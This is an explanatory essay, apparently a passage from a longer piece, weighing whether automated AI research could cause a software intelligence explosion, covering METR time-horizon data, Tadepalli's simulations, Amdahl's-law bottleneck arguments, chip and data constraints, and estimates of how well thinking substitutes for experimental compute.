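Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. The time horizon does not directly measure how long the AI itself takes, which is usually much less.

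The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. Tadepalli uses this faster rate.

To convert a horizon into a share of work, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is the share of research hours that people spend on tasks below that length. Tadepalli uses the tasks that METR timed with people to estimate how these hours are spread across task lengths. Above four hours, the data roughly fit a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the remaining hours in longer tasks. That fraction is about 40%, so every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. If AI could do half of all research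 work, one doubling would bring it to 80% and a second to 92%.

Part of the growth in horizons came from training models with more compute, which a software intelligence explosion can't rely on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms. On that assumption, if a laboratory's chips were fixed, its models' horizon would double about every nine months instead of every four. The human-only share would still shrink quickly enough to give capability returns of 3.45.

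The condition depends on how fast horizons grow, so it doesn't matter if METR's tasks are all easier than real research by the same factor. Other problems don't cancel out this way, such as the assumption of a sharp cutoff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore isn't all that makes a task hard for AI. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the deeper objection that some kinds of difficulty, such as the difficulty of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, may not be measurable in common units of time.

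The data on long tasks are also limited. Only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. METR warns that its horizon measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. If Tadepalli fits the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns then fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

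A bigger weakness is that METR chose these tasks to test AI models, not to represent how researchers spend their time. The tasks have clear goals and a computer can score them, whereas a research project may last for months and have no agreed measure of success. We can therefore infer little from the spread of task lengths in a test about how much of an AI laboratory's work consists of tasks longer than any given horizon.

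### What the 49% means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, which leads to an explosion in the model. In another 37%, AI's capability improved fast enough but its efficiency did not. The opposite happened in 7%, and neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7%.

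Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and its growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

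Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations draw from ranges that span the published estimates, and nobody knows how likely each value in those ranges is. Because the main estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1, about half the simulations were bound to land on each side of the threshold.

Small changes in method move that estimate across the threshold. Tadepalli averages four figures for efficiency growth, and one of them, at 0.09 a year, is about a tenth of the others. Leaving it out would raise efficiency returns to 1.26. One reason to keep it is that it covers only improvements that help equally at any scale. Most of the gains in training efficiency since 2012 came from methods that work better in larger training runs, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making its runs larger. Another reasonable change, which Ho and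 Whitfill made, is to count computing for experiments as research effort. That lowers efficiency returns to 0.8.

The model also assumes that all compute goes into running automated researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models can't slow progress in the model. It assumes too that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so it doesn't cover what happens once AI does all the research.

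It also doesn't fully solve the problem of Radford and the students. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, as if the laboratory had more copies of the old AI. Suppose Radford's main advantage is choosing which experiments to run. Once AI can choose experiments at all, the model treats enough mediocre choices as equal to one excellent choice. Tadepalli accepts this simplification, considering it more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. The model therefore omits an explosion driven by AI with much better research judgement than any person.

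### Longer thinking in place of a better model

The line between tasks a model can and can't do would matter less if a weaker model could succeed by thinking for longer or trying more often. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI expected that, for most language tasks, a model using 10 to 100 times as much inference could match one trained with about 10 times as much compute.

Extra inference could replace much more training where answers are easy to check. For example, a program can generate a huge number of candidate proofs and keep any that pass a proof checker. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that 100,000 to a million times as much inference might then replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training, though they had seen this only in programming problems and formal mathematics. When answers are hard to check, the model also has to pick out its best attempt, and extra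 attempts help much less.

Models that reason at length have since become standard, but the trade-off between training and inference compute looks similar. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,000 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts give about 14-fold.

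A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer AI researchers if it makes up for a weaker model by using more tokens. If the weaker model needs 14 times as many tokens to do the same work, and each token takes the same amount of compute, the laboratory can run only a fourteenth as many researchers. Smaller models usually need less compute per token, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

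Extra tokens also stop making up for weaker training at some point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores for models from every period level off as the models use more tokens, and better-trained models score higher at any given number of tokens. Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one did. On an easier test of using tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

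In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than such tests usually allow. Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets and solved harder tasks with them. Splitting the tokens among several independent attempts worked best on questions a model can answer without tools, and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where each step changes what the model has to work with next. Research often resembles such tasks, and that favours one better researcher over many separate ones.

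Some growth models still let quantity replace quality without limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the amount of inference by a measure of the AI model's quality. At the 2023 exchange rates, which they call out of date, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth 16% to 35% more inference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. That ratio may be reasonable for work both models can do, but on harder problems even 120 copies of the older model might make no progress.

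### Paying for more attempts at a research problem

METR (2026) tested this on a small but real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated from interviews and the contest's records that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour.

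METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the training program and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Spending more on the two older models would probably have achieved little, since their progress had stopped early.

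METR summarizes each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget below which the AI would make more progress than people and above which it would make less. This horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

Running the AI again each time it reaches its horizon may not get a laboratory around this limit, according to METR. If a model can find only certain kinds of improvement, the first run finds most of them and a second run adds few. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs."

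The dollar figures are rough. The horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. The agents spent most of their money on experiments, probably inefficiently, and earlier AI contributors had already found some of the improvements these agents could have found. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and even newer models have come out since.

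The older models stopped improving almost at once as spending rose, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining by roughly similar amounts each time spending on them doubled. METR expects that the returns from AI will at some point stop falling faster than the returns from people. People would then not be the better buy at any budget, and a laboratory could replace them on such problems by paying for more AI.

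## Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Some steps in research take the same time however fast the researchers think, so they take up a growing share of the total time as thinking speeds up. The agents in METR's speedrun test, for example, spent most of their money on experiments. If they had thought ten times as fast, they would have decided sooner what to try next, but each training run would have taken just as long. The sceptics' main objection to an intelligence explosion starts from cases like this.

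### How waiting limits the speedup

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 80 of them thinking and 20 waiting for results. If they think ten times as fast, the thinking takes 8 days and the project takes 28. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking can make it at most five times as fast.

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for the parts of a program that must run in order. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

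1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. As s grows, this approaches 1/(1 − p). The table shows how many times as fast the project becomes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |

The law assumes that the researchers carry out the same steps as before. If they use their extra thinking to find a plan with 10 days of waiting instead of 20, the limit rises from five to ten. The disagreement between sceptics and proponents is mostly about how much of the waiting a better thinker could avoid.

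### Whether brains hold research back

The AI researcher François Chollet made the objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence belongs to a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. Improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt but not the rest of the production line. Human brains, he wrote, were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." People have long been improving the tools they think with, yet Chollet saw only linear progress in science, with physics, for example, advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

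In an AI Podcast Clips interview, François Chollet accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he said that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He imagined AI researchers' brains running a thousand times as fast in a virtual world where they had computers but couldn't do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times as fast.

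By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold speedup would require the researchers to have spent less than 2% of their time waiting, which seems too little in a field where training runs last months. But Yudkowsky expected them to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner and use less computing. His figure depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones, and he had no measurement of that. Still, even a much smaller speedup would refute Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

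Yudkowsky also argued that people often get around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. This is good evidence that shortages don't usually stop growth for good. But the economy has grown by only a few percent a year, which gave people decades to find substitutes, so we can't tell from its history whether an AI could find them within months.

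Chollet argued that a mind needs experience of its environment. Yudkowsky agreed but saw no reason to assume that this takes a lot of calendar time. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It started with no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better at Go than any person. It could learn this quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which nobody can yet do for a living cell.

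### Experiments that take calendar time

The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he criticized a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how to design proteins, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives parts for a tiny machine that builds more advanced machines.

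Kelly objected that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to collect them from living organisms, and cells don't metabolize faster when the scientist thinks faster. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, but scientists still have to test them against those processes, which run at their own speed.

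These examples are a strong argument against instant results, but they don't support Kelly's conclusion that people needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetimes. He accepted that AI could speed up discovery and hoped it would do so significantly. Each experiment might still take months even if AI fitted ten years of medical progress into one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reply that abundant thinking would change which experiments scientists run. AI systems could reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments. They could also run more experiments in parallel and use simulations in fields such as biochemistry and materials science.

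AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, supports this reply. It predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and a predicted structure doesn't show everything a protein does in the body.

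It is harder to say how far better planning can reduce waiting in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which doubling the amount of thinking, with equipment and physical labour fixed, always raises research effort by about 62%. Under this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, so there is no ceiling of the kind Amdahl's law describes.

In a footnote, they try another formula, based on a suggestion by Trammell, in which each added researcher helps less because researchers take on the most easily divided tasks first. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology improve only about 13 times as fast, barely above the tenfold speedup they are arguing for. That estimate also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They concede that under this formula the case "no longer seems clear."

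They still think it more likely than not that advanced AI would bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics and computer science could advance far enough to make up for it.

### When one slow step is enough

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest, he writes, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. (This is true if the components take equal time. If the stubborn tenth takes up half the running time, the limit is two.)

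Thorstad expects software to run into such limits because computer scientists have long worked on methods such as search, and some of these methods may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and supply large amounts of energy. Thorstad accepts that they may do this faster, but finds it implausible that every step could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If even one step can't be sped up that much, it may delay the whole process.

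The argument works well against the growth Thorstad has in mind, in which machines rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It is weaker against more modest forecasts, since a process that can become only ten times as fast can still do a decade's work in a year. A bottleneck also limits only the improvements that depend on it, so the time it takes to open a mine does not delay the installation of better serving code.

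Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI developers would begin with the improvements that take effect soonest, turn to slower ones as those ran out, and work on shortening the delays. Developers can already shorten delays in software, for example by post-training an existing model or making a pretraining run shorter. There is much less evidence for the prediction that AI could also greatly shorten the time needed to build a chip factory.

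Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position. It predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but that friction will waste much of the added effort, so progress will continue without an intelligence explosion.

### From a chip design to a working chip

A new chip goes through several stages before it can run an AI. Engineers design and simulate the circuits, which a fast AI could speed up a great deal. A factory then has to learn to make the chip, which is especially difficult if it requires a new manufacturing process. Machines build the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. Finally, workers test the chips, mount them in servers and install the servers in a data centre with enough power and cooling.

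Forethought estimates that fitting new chip technology into an existing factory takes months, and that producing a large stock of the new chips takes many more. If existing factories can't make enough, a new one is needed, which takes years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse give one to three years for power plants and high-tech factories in general, not counting permits. Their fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months to build. These are rough figures from 2025.

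Nvidia released the V100, A100 and H100 two to three years apart. Because a company can work on several generations at once, each chip may have taken longer than that to develop.

Automating the design work would shorten only the first stage. Jed, a former engineer, likewise estimated that Intel would see a large gain in circuit design and none in developing the manufacturing process.

A better chip design also takes time to spread. Suppose factories making the old design add half as much computing power each year as AI companies already own. Switching to a chip twice as fast would raise the companies' growth in computing power that year from 50% to 100%. At the end of the year, they would have only a third more computing power than if the factories had kept making the old chip.

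### Three loops with different delays

AI could improve itself through software or hardware. Forethought distinguishes three loops by which this could happen. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress on its own.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
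|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on AI software | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and how to make them | Adapting factories and producing new chips: many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Building new factories: years | About 80% |

The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore the slowest to start. If the software loop stalls, Forethought thinks a slower explosion could still follow once AI and robots take over more of chip making. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three.

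The 50% for software reflects the estimates of r discussed earlier, which are close to 1. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with an r of about 5. They attribute 60% of this to human thinking, which leaves 3, and double that to 6 because faster chips also let developers train more capable models. They then lower r to about 4 because further improvements get harder to find, and perhaps somewhat further because many experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits. The result is still comfortably above 1.

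The 60% step is open to the same objection as MacAskill and Moorhouse's first formula. It assumes that extra thinking keeps helping at the same rate while factory experiments stay fixed. If those experiments limit progress, r for thinking alone could be much lower.

The argument that chip production could accelerate applies only once robots can do all the work of making robots, factories and chips, from mining to running the factories. Twice as many robots can then make twice as many of each, and any improvement in the robots' design makes output more than double, so progress accelerates. Scarce raw materials could slow this down, though new technology has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

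These percentages are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The three estimates also aren't independent. Davidson and colleagues point out that if physical bottlenecks already hold back most research, extra intelligence would help less in every loop.

A slow loop can still produce rapid growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could double their number in two years if all of them built factories. If only three quarters do, the number grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They expect much faster growth to be possible eventually, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. The flies show that physics allows complex things to multiply that quickly, but nobody knows how to build a chip factory that does.

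Building a factory will always take some time, and as with training runs, a minimum delay rules out infinite speed. Ord shows that even steadily shrinking delays may not be enough, because their total must be finite. If the rounds of a loop took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit. But a loop that needs new factories could still grow faster than exponentially. If three rounds of equal length multiplied the supply of chips by 2, then 4, then 8, the supply would end up 64 times as large.

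### Data that a data centre can produce

AI also needs suitable data to learn from, and thinking faster doesn't automatically provide it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three possible shortages. Developers may need more data of a kind they already have, better examples of skills their data already covers, or examples of skills it doesn't cover.

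Computers can produce a lot of data in areas where they can also check the answers. An AI can write mathematics problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass a check, or write programs and run tests on them. It can also play games against itself. AI companies have a further advantage when training models to do AI research, because the work happens on their own computers, so they can see where a model fails and write new exercises for it.

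Having too little data is the least worrying data problem for a software intelligence explosion, because much of software progress consists of getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Improving data quality may be harder. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress in recent years came from better data. The main exception, he says, is the move to training on problems with checkable answers, though even that depends on having good problems. He bases this on experience in the field, but the small-scale experiments by Patel and Han also suggest it, with better data providing about two thirds of the doublings in pretraining efficiency.

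This matters because forecasts of an intelligence explosion often extend the past trend in algorithmic progress. In the worst case, improvements in data would stop while methods kept improving as before. Progress would then be about a third as fast as the trend, and an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4.

Forethought expects progress on data to get harder but not stop. So far, developers have improved data mostly by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the best experts, people can no longer supply examples better than its own work. AI would have to make better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about a problem and then training on the result. It could also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

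New methods might also be harder for an AI to learn, because today's models learned about AI research from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If an AI invented a better kind of model, almost nobody would have written about it, so the AI might match a human expert at using the old methods but be worse at using its own invention. Its developer could generate thousands of worked examples, but that takes computing power, and the examples may not teach as well as human writing. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax".

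It argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of human data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

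The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. It could grow, perhaps because the work of more capable models is harder to check. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling of software takes only 3% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by slightly more than 3% per doubling would stop the acceleration.

### Data that people and factories hold

For many skills, the relevant data exist only in people's heads or don't exist yet. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported on a disagreement about how much this matters.

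Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that the need to learn from experience would slow down even the automation of AI research, because people learn some of the skills involved, such as choosing good research questions and running huge computing clusters, only by doing the work. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks AI developers would need months of recordings just to begin, and their first attempt at training on them would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

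Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for leading AI companies. He warned that rushing this work would "just produce slop," and he says a shortage of experts holds it back. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and the supply of such people is limited.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that future AI may need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Humans show that such efficiency is possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to find a way to achieve it. If 1,000 people in a given job then recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

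The strongest support for his view is that learning methods often work well outside the field they came from. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, worked first for text and later for images, sound and robot control.

This supports the claim that an efficient learning method would be widely useful, but not that AI would discover one quickly. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at inventing fundamentally new methods. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will match human efficiency, though it sees several other ways to reach it. It also recognizes that companies may refuse to share recordings that would let an AI copy what they do best.

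### Why some fields would speed up sooner

In biology, researchers often have to wait for changes in a living body. Transformer gives the example of a drug to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. An AI could run a thousand trials at once, but each would still take as long. Trials could be shorter if a chemical in the blood reliably predicted how people age, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against people who had grown old.

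Some of the waiting in medicine comes from institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring 15 days' notice. Governments could change such rules much faster than scientists could change human biology, but a faster AI can't change the rules without governments' agreement.

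Manufacturing depends less on finishing any single process early. Even if a factory always takes two years to build, a country with enough workers, machines and materials can build ten at once. Companies can also simulate changes to a production line before installing them, although they still have to check that the real machines behave as predicted.

AI software research has the fewest of these delays. Its experiments are computations, so researchers can shrink them, run several at once and often have a program score the results. They mostly wait for chips to finish calculations, rather than for cells to grow or a building to go up, and the same chips may also run the AIs doing the research.

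## Experiments that need the same chips

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea will work until they try it. To test a new way of arranging a model's layers, for example, they may train one model with the change and another without it, then compare them. These experiments run on the same kind of chips as automated researchers. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

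### How much compute goes into experiments

Using press reports about OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute to run models for users and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Epoch AI attributed only about $500 million of the research budget to final runs, meaning those that trained a model the company went on to release, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for trial runs, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

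Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending before going public. Final runs took up about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, for instance while researchers fix failed jobs.

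Running AI researchers has recently taken up a larger share of research compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still have been small in July. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

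So far, this growth has not necessarily reduced the number of experiments, because OpenAI has also been adding compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the stock of chips would stay fixed.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

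A laboratory with many researchers and few chips can put more thought into each experiment. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which appeared earlier as a measure of how well work on one research task can replace work on another. Here it measures how well thinking can replace compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

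where K is the compute used for experiments and L is the research labour of people and AIs together. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). When σ is 0, F equals whichever of K and L is smaller.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and automated researchers then increase L to 1,000 while K stays the same. If σ is 2, effort rises to (½ + ½√1,000)², or 266. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1/(½ + ½/1,000), which is just under 2.

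| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra thinking can help, as in Amdahl's law. The limit is very high if σ is just below 1 and very low if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu show how this affects the chances of an intelligence explosion on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, the shortage of compute stops mattering in the long run, and the outcome depends on whether the returns to research exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, those returns must first be multiplied by labour's weight in the formula, an adjustment Ho and Whitfill made when they cut their estimates by two thirds. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually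 slows. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case a fixed human staff could produce one too.

The table leaves the compute for experiments unchanged, but a laboratory could move chips between the two uses. Suppose it starts with half its chips running experiments and half running automated researchers, which then become 1,000 times as efficient. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory should keep only 3% of its chips for thinking and use the rest for experiments, and effort then rises 3.8-fold instead of twofold. If σ is 2, it should use nearly all its chips for thinking, and effort rises about 500-fold instead of 266-fold. Neither use can get more than twice the chips it started with, so moving chips at most doubles the result, a much smaller effect than that of σ.

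### One set of records, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year, each with estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of compute.

The method relies on computing having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace thinking, companies should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If they need the two in fixed proportions, they should hardly change the ratio. In the model, when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs buys 10^σ times as much of it per employee.

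Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute led to about 380 times as much compute per employee. At that value, thinking and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

They then assumed that as models get larger, researchers need larger experiments to find out what works. The useful quantity is then the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest training runs. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, more thinking would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

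A simplified example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's staff stays the same and both its research compute and its largest training run grow 300-fold. If we count operations, each employee now has 300 times as many, at a tenth of the price relative to wages. The company seems to have responded strongly to the lower price, which implies a σ of about 2.5. If we count full-sized experiments instead, each employee has as many as before, although each experiment costs 30 times as much relative to wages. The company hasn't cut back at all, which implies a σ of 0.

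We can't determine from the records which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu also lacked separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that if the number changed over time, the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong.

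The baseline estimate is not very stable either. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. But a σ that close to 1 would matter little at first, because with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level.

### Davidson's case against a tight limit

Tom Davidson tried to answer the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics had taken values of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing, for example, put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which would let unlimited AI labour make software progress only about five times as fast. Davidson had heard of economic estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and 100 times.

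He thinks these numbers are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from settings where labour per machine varied by only about a factor of two, and over that range different values of σ predict similar output. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises output by 46% if σ is 2, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. If labour instead rises a thousandfold, output is more than 100 times higher with a σ of 2 than with a σ of 0.5.

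The industrial studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson mentions a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. This is only a guess by a few people, but a sixfold speedup would be impossible if the ceiling were five.

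σ also generally seems to be higher over long periods than short ones, because companies need time to reorganize. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have no work for half of them, but its managers can eventually redesign the jobs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AIs to reorganize their research within days or weeks. That seems plausible for changes to software and research plans, but the AIs would still have to find useful work for thinkers who can't run more experiments.

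Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own thinking about what they could do with unlimited intelligent help. He grants that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

### Cheaper, smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing each one requires. Suppose a laboratory's chips can train 100 models of a certain quality in a year. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can train 1,000. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of automated researchers, even with a fixed number of chips.

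This works if experiments on models of the old quality remain useful. But the laboratory will also use the more efficient methods to train a better model with all its chips. An experiment at that scale takes as many chips as before, so the number of full-sized experiments doesn't rise.

Davidson replies that full-sized experiments can't be essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer full-sized experiments, yet progress didn't slow down. This is his best evidence against a σ near 0, though something else about the growth in training runs may have kept progress going.

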